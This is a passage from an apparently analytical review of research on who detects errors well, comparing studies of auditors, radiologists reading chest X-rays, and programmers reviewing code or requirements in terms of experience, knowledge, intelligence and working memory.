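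The managers at the two firms were equally good at recognising relevant factors, but those at the less successful firm accepted many more irrelevant ones. The more successful firm had a special form for assessing analytical risk, with detailed instructions on what to consider, while the other had no form and less detailed instructions. So managers with the same years of experience seem to have learned different amounts, depending on what their firm provided. But only 12 managers came from one firm and 16 from the other, divided between two tasks, and the key comparison at the more successful firm is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

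The second experiment examined how auditors weigh evidence once they have it. Another 64 auditors rated the risk in 16 cases, each described by five relevant factors. Bonner used each person's ratings to estimate the weight they gave each factor, then calculated how closely pairs of auditors agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Average agreement among managers was 0.74 on both control risk and analytical risk. Among juniors it was 0.47 on control risk and 0.20 on analytical risk. The gap between juniors and managers was twice as large on analytical risk, the task juniors hadn't learned.

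The significance test overstates the evidence for this difference because it counts the 521 pairs of auditors as separate observations, although each of the 64 auditors belongs to many pairs. A more basic problem is that the study measures agreement rather than accuracy. Bonner used agreement because nobody knows the correct weights, and she cites work by Ashton in which agreement and accuracy correlated highly in two accounting studies. But people who have learned from the same textbooks can agree and all be wrong, and if experienced auditors set the standard, a junior who disagrees with them for a good reason looks unskilled.

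Earlier experiments that she describes support her argument that task knowledge matters. In one, by Marchant, experienced auditors were better than inexperienced ones at using an analogy to explain an unexpected change in a client's figures, but no better at a general test of analogies. In another, by Ashton and Brown, auditors with one year's service judged payroll controls no differently from those with three or more. They all gave most weight to whether the company divided duties between different people, which is among the first things auditors learn.

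Experience also adds to what auditors know about errors. In *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, Tubbs (1992) gave 95 people at four levels of experience 15 minutes to list possible errors in a typical company's sales, receivables and cash receipts. Those with more experience listed more errors, more unusual errors and fewer incorrect items. This should help in an audit, since people are unlikely to look for an error they have never thought of.

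*The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality* (Carrasco, 2016) reports a recent experiment that counted the errors participants found. It examined what happens when firms send basic audit work to service centres, so that new auditors review such work without ever having done it. Accounting students either prepared or reviewed some audit tests, and then everyone reviewed a second set of papers containing seeded errors. Those who had prepared tests found more of the mechanical errors, so a single session of preparing tests improved error detection, at least among novices and for mechanical errors. The presence of a senior auditor also raised the number of errors found, especially among those who had prepared tests first. This suggests that some errors are missed through lack of effort or attention, which neither an intelligence test nor a knowledge test would measure.

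### Learning the categories first

Auditors sort errors mainly by transaction cycle (the part of the business where the error arose, such as sales or purchases) or by audit objective (the kind of thing that went wrong). For example, recording a sale that never happened violates the objective of validity, and leaving an unpaid bill out of the books violates completeness.

Auditors take years to learn categories of error on the job. In a study by Frederick and others that Bonner, Libby and Nelson describe, audit managers grouped errors by meaning, while students grouped them by similar wording. Auditors with about a year's experience, who had already met many errors, nearly matched the managers at sorting them by transaction cycle but not by audit objective.

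Bonner and colleagues tested whether this wastes the early experience. They taught students, standing in for new auditors, either the cycles or the objectives. The students then saw a series of errors, some kinds more often than others, and estimated how often each kind had appeared. Their estimates followed the real frequencies more closely for the categories they had learned beforehand. Some students then received definitions, explanations and full lists of the other categories, but this didn't remove the disadvantage.

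The likely reason is that people seem to store a separate memory trace of each event and compare the number of traces when asked how common it was. If a student didn't think of an error as a validity error when it appeared, its trace is hard to find under that category later, because learning the category afterwards doesn't change how the error was stored.

Prior teaching also increased the effect of experience on later audit decisions, such as where to spend time. This may be one reason why years of service predict so little, since auditors who already know the categories of error learn more from the same errors. However, the experiment compressed years of work into a short exercise, and real auditors can reread old files or discuss them with colleagues. It also tested whether people learned which errors are common, which helps them decide where to look but is only part of finding an error.

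### When the task doesn't match the way knowledge is organised

Even well-learned knowledge can be hard to use if the task requires it to be organised differently. Experienced auditors tend to organise errors in memory first by audit objective and then by transaction cycle. Audit plans are usually organised by cycle, and auditors assess which objectives are at risk in each one.

Suppose an auditor has seen 50 validity errors, 40 of them in sales, and 50 completeness errors, 20 of them in sales. The auditor can work out what share of validity errors occur in sales by thinking only about validity errors, which gives 40 out of 50, or 80%. To work out what share of sales errors are validity errors, the auditor has to pick the sales errors out of both groups, which gives 40 out of 60, or 67%. With ten audit objectives instead of two, the auditor would have to search ten groups.

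Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995), in *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning*, showed a series of errors to 47 auditors from one large firm, who had just over three years' experience on average. They then asked the auditors some questions that started from the objective and others that started from the cycle. The error frequencies the auditors had just seen influenced their answers only when the question started from the objective. Similarly, the auditors used what they had seen when dividing hours of audit work between cycles for a given objective, but not when dividing hours between objectives for a given cycle, as an ordinary audit plan requires.

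Yet the auditors were equally good at estimating the overall frequency of errors in each cycle and under each objective. They had learned the frequencies but couldn't recall them in the form the task required, a problem that a test of their knowledge could easily have missed. A planning form that starts from the objectives might be enough to fix this, though Nelson and colleagues point out that organising by objective has its own advantages, such as helping auditors trace an error to its source.

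Knowledge can also lead to mistakes in logic. In an experiment by Frederick and Libby that Bonner describes, auditors read about a weakness in a company's controls and judged how likely various errors were. Experienced auditors, who knew which errors tend to follow from which weakness, rated a combination of two such errors as more likely than either error alone, although a combination cannot be more likely than either of its parts. Inexperienced auditors rated the combination as more likely than only one of the two errors.

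### The intelligence of audit partners

Researchers can study intelligence in real audits in Sweden because for decades nearly all men there took an intelligence test at about 18, before military service. In *IQ and Audit Quality*, Kallunki, Kallunki and colleagues (2019) matched these scores to audits that the same men later led as partners. The data covered 407 lead auditors and accounts from 2000 to 2009, according to Aalto University's *Auditing is about teamwork*.

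Partners with higher scores wrote more accurate going-concern reports, in which auditors warn if a company may not survive. This measure is useful because the reports can be checked against whether the company survived, without relying on expert judgment. Higher-scoring partners also earned higher fees. There was only weak evidence that their clients made fewer unusual accounting adjustments that raise reported profit, which researchers treat as a sign that managers have made the company's results look better than they were.

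The partners took the test years before they led an audit, so auditing can't have raised their scores. But *Yes, an Auditor's IQ Score Really Matters* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), which describes earlier work by some of the same researchers, reports that more intelligent partners had larger and more complex clients. That makes it hard to separate the partner's effect from the client's. Partners also work in teams, which probably reduces the influence of any one person's intelligence.

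The earlier work also suggests roughly how strongly the profession selects for intelligence. Among 367 male partners, scores followed a bell curve, and 14% were no higher than the average for the whole population. The average partner would have an IQ of about 111 if partners' scores have an SD of 10 points, or about 116 if the SD is 15, as in the general population. A correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and some skill in the general population would shrink to about 0.21 among partners in the first case and wouldn't shrink in the second. So range restriction may hide part of the effect of intelligence among auditors, but probably not most of it.

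An Iranian study, *Impact of Auditor Intelligence Quotient on Audit Quality*, also found that auditors with higher IQs delivered better audits. Its regression had a McFadden R² of 0.163, a measure of how well a model fits yes-or-no outcomes. The paper reports this as 16% of the differences explained, but a McFadden R² isn't a share of variance, so it can't be compared with the percentages from other studies.

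Knowledge and relevant experience predict the quality of real audits too. Carrasco cites a 2015 study by Ernstberger and others in which lead auditors' technical knowledge was associated with better audits. A research summary from the American Accounting Association reports that partners with more experience in a client's industry delivered more accurate financial reporting and allowed fewer questionable adjustments. Industry experience is closer to task knowledge than total years of service are, so Bonner's results suggest that it should help.

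## Radiologists and novices finding nodules in chest X-rays

A lung nodule is a small growth that appears as a spot on a chest X-ray and may be an early cancer. Ribs or the heart can partly hide it. *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* (2023) cites error rates in medical imaging from under 1% to around 10%, and attributes most of them to readers failing to spot an abnormality rather than misjudging one they had spotted.

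X-rays have an advantage over accounts for research on error detection, because a more detailed scan can confirm whether a nodule was there. Researchers have also measured the same group of people on experience, fluid intelligence and success at finding nodules.

### A test that novices can take

In *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging*, Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier (2017) developed the Vanderbilt Chest Radiograph Test to measure how well people learn to find nodules. Each of the 78 questions shows two chest X-rays side by side. One of the four lungs contains a cancerous nodule, and the person clicks on the lung they think it is in, with no time limit. The screen then shows the nodule circled in red for two seconds. Two additional questions check whether people are paying attention. Guessing gets 25% right. Because everyone has to pick one lung each time, being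 quick to suspect a nodule doesn't raise someone's score.

On the test, 108 people recruited online averaged 53% (SD 10 points). Five medical professionals, two fully trained in chest radiology and three still in training, averaged 82%. In pilot tests without feedback, novices did no better than guessing, so the 53% mostly reflects what people learned while taking the test.

The test is easier than real work in one way, because there is always exactly one nodule to find. A radiologist looking at a patient's X-ray doesn't know whether it contains any nodules.

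### How much experience and ability explain

In *Both fluid intelligence and visual object recognition ability relate to nodule detection*, Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier (2018) gave the nodule detection test to radiologists and people outside radiology. They also measured fluid intelligence and object recognition ability, the ability to tell similar objects apart. Radiological experience explained about 50% of the variance in test scores, and the two abilities together explained another 15%.

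Experience explains 50% of the variance in test scores, and the two abilities explain another 15%, which is 30% of what experience leaves unexplained. Among people with equal experience, the best combination of the two abilities would therefore correlate about 0.55 with test scores (the square root of 0.30). Some of the remaining differences are due to chance. The novices' scores in the 2017 study had a reliability of 0.80, so about a fifth of the variance was noise. If that was also true among people of equal experience in the 2018 study, noise would account for 10 of the 50 percentage points left unexplained by experience, and the abilities would explain 15 of the other 40, or nearly 38%.

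The 0.55 is for both abilities together, so the correlation for fluid intelligence alone must be lower. If each ability contributed half of the 15%, fluid intelligence would explain about 15% of the variance that experience doesn't explain, a correlation of about 0.39.

The 50% for experience depends on the mix of radiologists and novices in the sample. With the averages and spreads in the 2017 study, the difference between professionals and novices would explain 74% of the variance if half the sample were professionals, but only 43% if a tenth were. Among radiologists alone, experience would presumably explain much less. The 30% is a better guide for choosing between people at the same level, since it is a share of the differences among people with equal experience.

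Some of the skill attributed to experience may also be ability that radiologists had before they trained. Four of the five professionals in the 2017 study took an object recognition test, and all four scored above the average of about 72%. The two chest specialists both scored 94%. Sunday and colleagues suggest that people with very good visual skills may be more likely to choose medical imaging and succeed in it, but four people are far too few to show this.

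### The ability to tell similar objects apart

Object recognition ability, which psychologists call *o*, is the ability to tell apart objects of the same kind, such as two keys. They measure it with computer-generated objects that nobody has seen before, so that birdwatchers or car enthusiasts have no advantage. In one test, people study six of these objects, then repeatedly pick out a studied object from a set of three, at first shown from the same angle and later from a new one. In another, an object appears for a fraction of a second, and people say whether the next object is the same one. Researchers average the scores from two such tests so that being good at one kind of test or object affects the result less.

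Object recognition ability seems to be quite general. *Is domain-general object recognition ability a novel construct?* (Smithson and Gauthier, 2026) reviews a 2019 experiment that used five kinds of invented object and three kinds of test for each. A single factor explained 89% of the variance in people's abilities with the five kinds. In another study, the ability to recognise invented objects correlated 0.98 with the ability to recognise familiar ones, such as birds and planes, after the researchers allowed for measurement error.

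*o* is also largely separate from IQ, though the two are related. Smithson and Gauthier report that general intelligence explained little of what recognition tests with different invented objects had in common. However, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, found a correlation of 0.43 between *o* and a short battery of intelligence tests. That is nearly as high as the correlation between aptitude and job knowledge in the US military. The reason to treat *o* as a separate ability is that it predicts some things intelligence doesn't. Isabel Gauthier, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, is an author of nearly all the research on *o* described here, so replications by other groups would be useful.

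Chow and colleagues' main experiment is a good example of *o* predicting something that intelligence doesn't. They showed 250 people pairs of faces for a second and a half and asked which face was real and which was made by AI. Scores correlated 0.20 with *o* but only 0.08 with general intelligence. In an earlier group of 250 people, experience with AI correlated −0.03 with scores. Across both groups, the top tenth in *o* chose correctly 67% of the time and the bottom tenth 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

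These correlations are small, and the faces came from an early image generator because people can hardly detect newer fakes at all. The measure of experience was a questionnaire about how familiar people were with AI and how often they used it. They also got feedback on only three practice pairs, and longer practice with feedback might well have helped. (The language model GPT-4o got 56 of 60 pairs right, while the average person got about 39.)

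Among novices, the link between *o* and finding nodules in X-rays is also modest. In the 2017 study, scores on one test with invented objects correlated 0.23 with the number of nodules found, explaining about 5% of the variance. That correlation is far below the joint figure of 0.55 from 2018, partly because a single test measures *o* less well and partly because the 0.55 includes fluid intelligence.

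*Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* suggests that *o* matters more when people find out whether they were right. In this study, 244 people learned to pick the cancerous blood cell out of three. Half got feedback on each of their 60 attempts, and in this group *o* correlated 0.26 with accuracy. The others got feedback only on the first ten, and the correlation was 0.11, too weak to show that *o* helped at all. If other abilities work the same way, talented checkers who are never told about the errors they missed may gain little from their talent.

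### What training changes

Radiologists often notice that something is wrong with an X-ray before they have time to search it. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine showed X-rays for a fifth of a second. Experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of about 1.

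Bilalić and colleagues compared 16 radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000 X-rays, with 18 final-year medical students. Students are a better comparison group than the general public because they have been through much the same selection as the radiologists and probably differ less from them in intelligence. After seeing an X-ray for a fifth of a second, the radiologists clearly did better than chance, but the students did not. After half a second, the students were still at chance, while the radiologists reached a d′ of about 1.5. If the radiologists were equally ready to say yes or no, that would mean catching 77% of abnormalities and raising false alarms on 23% of normal X-rays.

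Turning the X-rays upside down made the radiologists worse at finding abnormalities, and extra time no longer helped them. These were as large and as dark as before, so the radiologists must have been relying partly on familiarity with how a chest normally looks.

In a second experiment, a red star marked the spot to judge before the X-ray appeared. The students now did well above chance. The radiologists were still better, but by a d′ of only about 0.6, compared with about 1 in the first experiment. Turning the X-rays upside down made no difference. So training seems to help radiologists more with finding the suspicious part of an image than with judging a part that someone has pointed out. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first experiment included diseases such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, while the second used only nodules, which may be easier to recognise.

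The gap was smaller in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* (Carrigan, Curby and colleagues, 2019), which tested 26 radiologists, six of them still in training, and 26 novices of similar age who had never read chest X-rays. After seeing an X-ray for a fifth of a second, the radiologists had a d′ of 0.74 and were right 63% of the time, while the novices had a d′ of 0.26 and were right 54% of the time. Everyone had already seen the same X-rays in earlier tasks, which probably raised both groups' scores. Radiologists usually have a d′ between 1.0 and 2.5 when they can look for as long as they like, so a careful search adds a lot to the first impression.

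The skill doesn't seem to extend beyond medical images. Bilalić and colleagues cite several studies in which radiologists were no better than other people at similar tasks with ordinary scenes and objects. Radiological training is therefore less likely to explain the four professionals' high scores with invented objects.

### Missing what nobody asked about

Expertise offers much less protection against errors that people aren't looking for. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five sets of lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last set. 20 of them missed it, and more than half of those had looked straight at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024). Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something unexpected in plain view while concentrating on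 something else.

The radiologists were better at finding nodules than 25 people without medical training. Four radiologists noticed the gorilla, and none of the untrained people did. If expertise made no difference, all four people who noticed it would be radiologists about 5% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that experts are more likely to notice it.

The same thing happens with findings that matter to patients. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass, which 33 of them didn't report. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans they read each week predicted who reported it.

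Radiologists can miss far fewer lesions when they know what to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with a known type of lesion. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average, missing only 4 or 5. Telling a referee to check for a particular statistical mistake might have a similar effect, but it could also make the referee less likely to notice others.

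Intelligence doesn't seem to help people much in noticing unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples in which neither fluid intelligence nor the other standard measures of cognitive ability strongly predicted who would notice them. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* (Kreitz, Furley and colleagues, 2015) used four tasks, and working memory capacity predicted noticing in only one, and only weakly. These experiments may understate the role of ability, because each person usually gets only one chance to notice an unexpected object, and a single yes-or-no result is a very unreliable measure.

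The evidence is mixed on whether expertise reduces inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can make it worse, but also cites a study in which skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard. Experience may help most when the unexpected thing is relevant to the expert's job, but the radiologists who missed the breast mass are a clear exception.

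### From images to arguments

People can also miss unexpected things in a text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports to interpret, with three minutes for each. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For some doctors it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the others it was a normal finding from an eye examination, in a report on a scan of the chest and abdomen, and only 22% noticed. Some doctors may have noticed the sentence without writing it down. Senior doctors noticed it more often than those in training (61% against 43%), but with so few doctors the difference could be due to chance.

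This is fairly close to what a referee does. Errors in research papers usually look more like the eye examination than like *Doctor Who*, since a wrong sample size, for example, is still a number where a number is expected.

The results on ability are harder to apply to arguments. A wrong step in a proof usually looks much like a correct one, so the reader has to work out whether it follows from the steps before it. *o* has no obvious role in that, but fluid intelligence and working memory might well matter more than they do for X-rays.

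Knowledge could also matter more for finding errors in arguments than the X-ray test suggests. The novices in the 2017 study took 27 minutes on average and scored about halfway between guessing and the professionals' score. Someone who spends 27 minutes on a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may still not understand what the theorem says.

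## Programmers reviewing code

In most software teams, someone other than the author reads each change to a program before the team accepts it. The reviewer usually sees the old and new versions side by side and comments on anything that looks wrong. Two lines of a program can conflict even though every line looks normal by itself. Finding such an error takes the kind of reasoning a proof requires, so code review is a good test of whether working memory matters more for checking arguments than for checking images.

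### An error in two places

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed three changes to jEdit, a text editor that none of them had worked on. The first change had 31 lines and 3 errors. The other two had 490 lines with 9 errors and 233 lines with 10. The researchers added 19 of the 22 errors, and the other 3 were already in the original code.

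They classed 6 of the 22 as delocalized defects, errors that are impossible or much harder to find without combining information from several places. One of these was in the small change, which lets users rearrange the columns in a file browser. One file defines an operation for moving a column, which expects the old position first, then the new one. Another file uses the operation but supplies the new position first. When the user drags a column from position 2 to position 5, the program instead moves the column at position 5 to position 2 in its internal list.

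Neither part looks wrong by itself. The reviewer has to remember the order in the definition while reading the other file, or think to go back and check. Moving a column by one place gives the right result either way, so a quick trial might not reveal the error. The same change also has two localized errors, in the lines that check whether the positions are valid. Their limits are off by one, and a reviewer can see this without looking anywhere else.

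On average, the reviewers found 8.4 of the 22 errors (38%). In the two large changes, they found about 38% of the localized errors but only 27% of the delocalized ones.

### What went with finding more errors

After the reviews, 45 of the 50 programmers took a working memory test. They solved simple sums, saw a letter after each one, and then had to recall the letters in order. Each correct letter earned a point, up to 50.

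Baum and colleagues measured associations with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of reviewers. It is the share of pairs in which the person with the better memory also found more errors, minus the share in which that person found fewer, with an adjustment for ties. Like r, it runs from −1 to 1, but it is usually smaller for the same relationship. If the data follow bell curves, a τ of 0.24 corresponds to an r of about 0.37.

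| Kendall's τ with errors found | All errors | Delocalized | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Professional experience | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Current review practice | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Time spent on the reviews | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Working memory was associated with finding delocalized errors (r = 0.37) but not localized ones. This would be expected if working memory helps reviewers keep one part of the code in mind while they read another. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 45 people and six errors, and the correlation could easily be 0.1 or 0.6 in a larger group.

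Reviewers with more professional experience tended to find more errors of both kinds, as did those who currently review code more often. The link with review frequency may not be causal, since teams may give more reviews to people who are good at them. The height of the reviewer's screen correlated 0.21 with the total number of errors found, nearly as much as professional experience did. This may be because a taller screen shows more code at once, but it may also be because developers at one company, who took part in a quiet room on standard equipment, tended both to have taller screens and to find more errors.

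To separate the predictors, Baum and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how many more errors people found for each extra point or minute when the other predictors stay the same:

delocalized errors found = −3.69 + 0.0865 × memory score + 0.0215 × minutes + 0.27 × level of review practice + 0.85 if at the company

The SD of the working memory scores was 7.05 points, so a score one SD higher was associated with finding 0.61 more delocalized errors (7.05 × 0.0865). That is nearly 30% of the average, which was 2.1 of the 6 errors. In the same equation, about 28 more minutes of reviewing was associated with the same increase (0.61 / 0.0215). Reviewers spent about an hour in total on the three reviews.

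Extra review time seems more useful than greater working memory, because it was also associated with finding more localized errors. In a separate regression for all 22 errors, each additional minute was associated with finding 0.068 more errors, or nearly two more for 28 minutes. Working memory had too little effect on the total to be included. But people who chose to take longer may also have been more careful or more interested, so requiring a hurried reviewer to spend another half hour might not lead them to find two more errors.

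All of these figures are associations, since nobody experimentally changed working memory, and the memory score may partly reflect fluid intelligence. The researchers also used a statistical procedure to choose the four predictors from about a dozen candidates. With so few participants, this tends to select predictors that fit the data well by chance and to exaggerate their effects.

Other features of the experiment probably hide some of the effect of memory. Half the people who took the memory test scored 45 or more out of 50, so the test could hardly distinguish among the best. A perfect score was only 1.1 SD above average, so it's also risky to extend the 0.61 to people several SD above average. Of the 92 people who started the experiment, 42 didn't finish. The dropouts had less review practice and did worse on the small change, so the remaining reviewers were probably more alike than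 developers in general.

Baum and colleagues conclude that people largely learn to be good reviewers rather than being born that way. This goes beyond their evidence, because they measured one ability with one short test, in a group already selected in several ways, and didn't test programming knowledge. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a developer with ordinary working memory can be as good as anyone at finding localized errors, which were 16 of the 22 errors.

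### Memory while reading, or knowledge from earlier

An earlier study, *Programming skill, knowledge, and working memory among professional software developers* (2011), suggested a different role for working memory. Bergersen and Gustafsson found that it influenced programming skill through programming knowledge, which also depended on experience. They drew on investment theory, which holds that people gain knowledge by applying their general abilities to learning. Their finding resembles the path model of soldiers' job performance, in which most of the effect of intelligence also came through knowledge.

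If working memory helped reviewers only by helping them acquire knowledge, it should have helped them find localized errors too, since those also require knowledge. For example, a reviewer needs to know how programs count positions to notice that a limit is off by one. Yet the correlation between working memory and finding localized errors was practically zero. The simplest explanation is that memory mainly helped reviewers while they were reading the code. However, the localized errors may have required only knowledge that nearly all professional developers have, in which case they couldn't show whether memory also helps through knowledge.

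The two studies also measured different things. Writing programs draws on methods learned over years, while reviewing unfamiliar code for an hour depends more on following what is on the screen. A reviewer who has worked on the same program for years may not need to hold the definition in mind, because they already know it. Baum and colleagues removed that advantage by choosing a program that was new to everyone, which may have made working memory look more important than it is in ordinary teams.

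### Errors in requirements

Before programmers write code, someone usually writes down what the program must do. Errors in these requirements can be expensive, because people may build a lot on them before anyone notices. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026) tested whether working memory and the ability to rotate objects mentally affect how well people find such errors.

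In one experiment, 38 master's students in Madrid checked the requirements for two video games against a list of 15 quality rules. They had only text for one game, and text with a diagram of the system's steps for the other. The documents contained 96 and 87 violations of the rules, including some that the students correctly reported but the researchers hadn't anticipated.

The score combined the share of all violations that a student found with the share of the student's reports that were correct. For example, if a document has 90 violations and a student reports 60, of which 45 are real, the student has found 50% of the violations and been right 75% of the time, which gives a score of 0.60. Unlike a simple count of violations found, this score penalises students who object to everything. The average score was 0.47 with text alone and 0.46 with the diagram.

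Broccia and colleagues report an interaction between working memory, mental rotation and the format. Students who were strong in both abilities did worse with the diagram, perhaps because they tried to take in too much at once. The evidence is weak, because the interaction explained only 2.6% of the variance and its p-value of 0.077 counts as significant only under the researchers' threshold of 0.10, not the usual 0.05. More than half the students also had a perfect score on mental rotation, so the result depends heavily on the minority who didn't.

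The pattern was the opposite when students explained why something was a violation, and strong students gained from the diagram. That result was clearly significant, but the typical explanation earned the full 4 points, so a few people could again have produced the result.

Working memory's separate effect on the detection score was far from significant in this experiment, but that result is not a useful test of whether memory helps by itself. The figure seems to describe someone with a mental rotation score of zero, and nobody scored below 0.775. Broccia and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sharif and others on errors in software diagrams, in which working memory and mental rotation correlated only weakly and inconsistently with performance. Neither study separated delocalized errors from localized ones, so their totals could have hidden an effect like the one in code review.

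### How much experience helps

Theories of software review have given more weight to expertise than to general ability. *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews* (Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues, 2000) uses a theory of group behaviour to explain why some reviews work better than others, and argues that expertise is a major influence on performance. Researchers have mostly tested this idea by asking people about their experience.

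In *Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?*, Wong and Wilson (2003) had 192 Australian undergraduates spend an hour looking for errors in a software design. The number of real errors found correlated 0.18 with experience of reviewing and 0.05 with experience of working in the software industry. They conclude that experience is critical, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only 3% of the variance. They also mark the 0.05 correlation as significant, though one that small could easily be chance in a group of this size.

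Experience was more clearly related to the quality of the reports. Students who had reviewed software before submitted fewer reports that were too vague to use (a correlation of −0.26), which helps because an author can't correct an error from a report that doesn't explain it. But the students had very little experience, averaging three months of reviewing and eleven months in the industry, so the study can't show the effect of ten years' experience.

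Professional developers differ a great deal too. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, compiled results from several experiments in which people inspected requirements or designs. In one with developers at the US space agency NASA, the worst inspector of one document found 6% of the errors and the best found 93%. In another, with students inspecting a design for a parking garage system, the range was only 5% to 21%. (These are extremes, so they partly reflect luck and the number of people who took part.)

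Carver looked for the causes of these differences by reanalysing the earlier experiments and then comparing the patterns with new data from Brazil. Reviewers with experience as developers tended to find more errors in requirements. Inspection experience helped when people had gained it with the same style of inspection, which fits the finding that audit managers were better mainly at the tasks they had learned. He also singles out software testing experience, perhaps because testers routinely think about how a program could fail.

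Inspectors who knew the subject well found more errors in requirements but fewer in designs. Someone checking requirements has no earlier document to compare them with, so it helps to know how a parking garage or a bank works. A design inspector can compare the design with the requirements, but Carver suggests that inspectors who know the subject may rely on their own assumptions instead and miss places where the two documents disagree.

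That would be another case of knowledge hindering a checker, but it needs a better test. At least in the requirements inspections, the people with and without this knowledge worked on different documents, so one document may have been harder. Carver was using the old data to generate hypotheses, and many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The participants also rated their own experience.

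In another experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known security weaknesses. These included SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real weaknesses also tended to report more false ones. So, as with Anna and Ben, ranking the developers by weaknesses found would partly rank them by their thresholds.

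The experiment with jEdit can't rule out the same problem. Its reviewers were told to report anything suspicious even if they weren't sure, and their scores didn't count false alarms. Reviewers with more professional experience may therefore have found more errors partly because they were more confident about objecting. This is less likely to explain the association with working memory, because a greater willingness to report errors should have raised the number of localized errors found as well.

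These findings don't refute the theory of Sauer and colleagues, because experience may be as poor a proxy for expertise in code review as it is in ordinary jobs. The experiments described here show that years of experience and job history poorly predict who will review well. They don't show how well knowledge would predict it, because none of them thoroughly tested reviewers' knowledge and compared the results with the errors each reviewer found.

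### Whether prompts and checklists narrow the gap

Prompting reviewers who miss an error can show whether they lack the knowledge to find it or just didn't think to use it. In an online experiment, 146 people, most of them developers, each reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Those who missed the problem got an explicit warning about it and looked again. A significant number then found it, so they already knew enough to recognise it.

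Many others still missed the problem after the warning, especially when the code didn't make a familiar kind of attack obvious. For them, the warning apparently couldn't replace knowledge or reasoning. The experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. People who often reviewed code or thought about security while programming were also more likely to find the problem, which fits the association between review practice and errors found in jEdit.

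Checklists have worked well in formal inspections, where a team works through a document in set stages, but it's less clear how much they help in the quicker reviews that most programmers do today. Broccia and colleagues describe an experiment by Rong and others in which a checklist guided first-year students through a code review but did not significantly improve how efficiently they found errors. In another, by Porter and others, graduate students who followed specific scenarios found more errors in requirements than those who used a checklist or no set method.

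The contents of the checklist probably matter a lot. A question like "Is the code correct?" doesn't help the reviewer find errors. An item like "For each operation, compare the order of the inputs here with the order in its definition" lets the reviewer find the error in the column example by looking up the order, without having to remember it or suspect a problem. Such an item could help people with weaker working memory more than others, although these experiments didn't test that. It wouldn't help anyone find a delocalized error of a kind that the checklist's author hadn't foreseen.

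Baum and colleagues report that Dunsmore and others developed a reading method for finding delocalized errors. The method had no significant effect on the share of errors people found, but in a later experiment another team found that it made them more efficient.

A method can improve average performance without narrowing the gap between reviewers. Carver found that giving people a set technique often cancelled out the effect of experience. He couldn't tell whether the technique had raised the beginners' performance or lowered the experts', so it may not help teams with many beginners. An expert who has to follow someone else's steps may give up a better method of their own.

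An experiment tested whether experts need less detailed instructions than beginners. Experienced testers with general instructions found 22% of the errors in a requirements document. Beginners found 21% with step-by-step instructions and 27% with general ones. The detailed steps gave beginners no visible advantage, but the groups were small, and removing one outlier from each of two groups brought the beginners' figures to 21% and 22%. Some of the students also thought the errors were easy enough to find without any technique.

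In a second experiment, Carver tested a simple form of training. Students worked in 13 pairs, with one inspecting a document while the other watched, then swapped roles for a different document. Those who watched first found 15.7% of the errors, compared with 15.8% for those who inspected first. Yet members of seven pairs reported that watching had helped the second inspector understand or carry out the steps, and five pairs mentioned greater confidence or efficiency. Watching apparently made people feel better prepared without making them better at finding errors, so a team should measure the effect of its training rather than rely on trainees' opinions.

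### Making the code easier to check

Teams can also give reviewers smaller changes to read. One error in the small jEdit change put two inputs in the wrong order, and reviewers found it 76% of the time. They found the two similar errors in the 490-line change only 32% to 40% of the time.

This difference of around 40 percentage points is much larger than the one associated with working memory. Reviewers whose working memory was one SD higher found on average 0.61 more of the six delocalized errors, a detection rate about 10 percentage points higher. Everyone reviewed the small change first, while they were fresh, which somewhat exaggerates the advantage of small changes. But reviewers did about equally badly on these errors whether the large change came second or third, so tiredness probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

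Baum and colleagues tested whether large changes overload reviewers' memory by checking whether people with weaker working memory lost the most when they moved from the small change to the large one. They found no clear sign of this, but had too few participants to rule it out. Reviewers may instead have read the large changes less carefully.

Splitting a large change into small ones can also make delocalized errors harder to find. If the definition is in Monday's review and the code that uses it is in Thursday's, the reviewer has to remember the definition for three days. A team would need to keep related parts in the same review.

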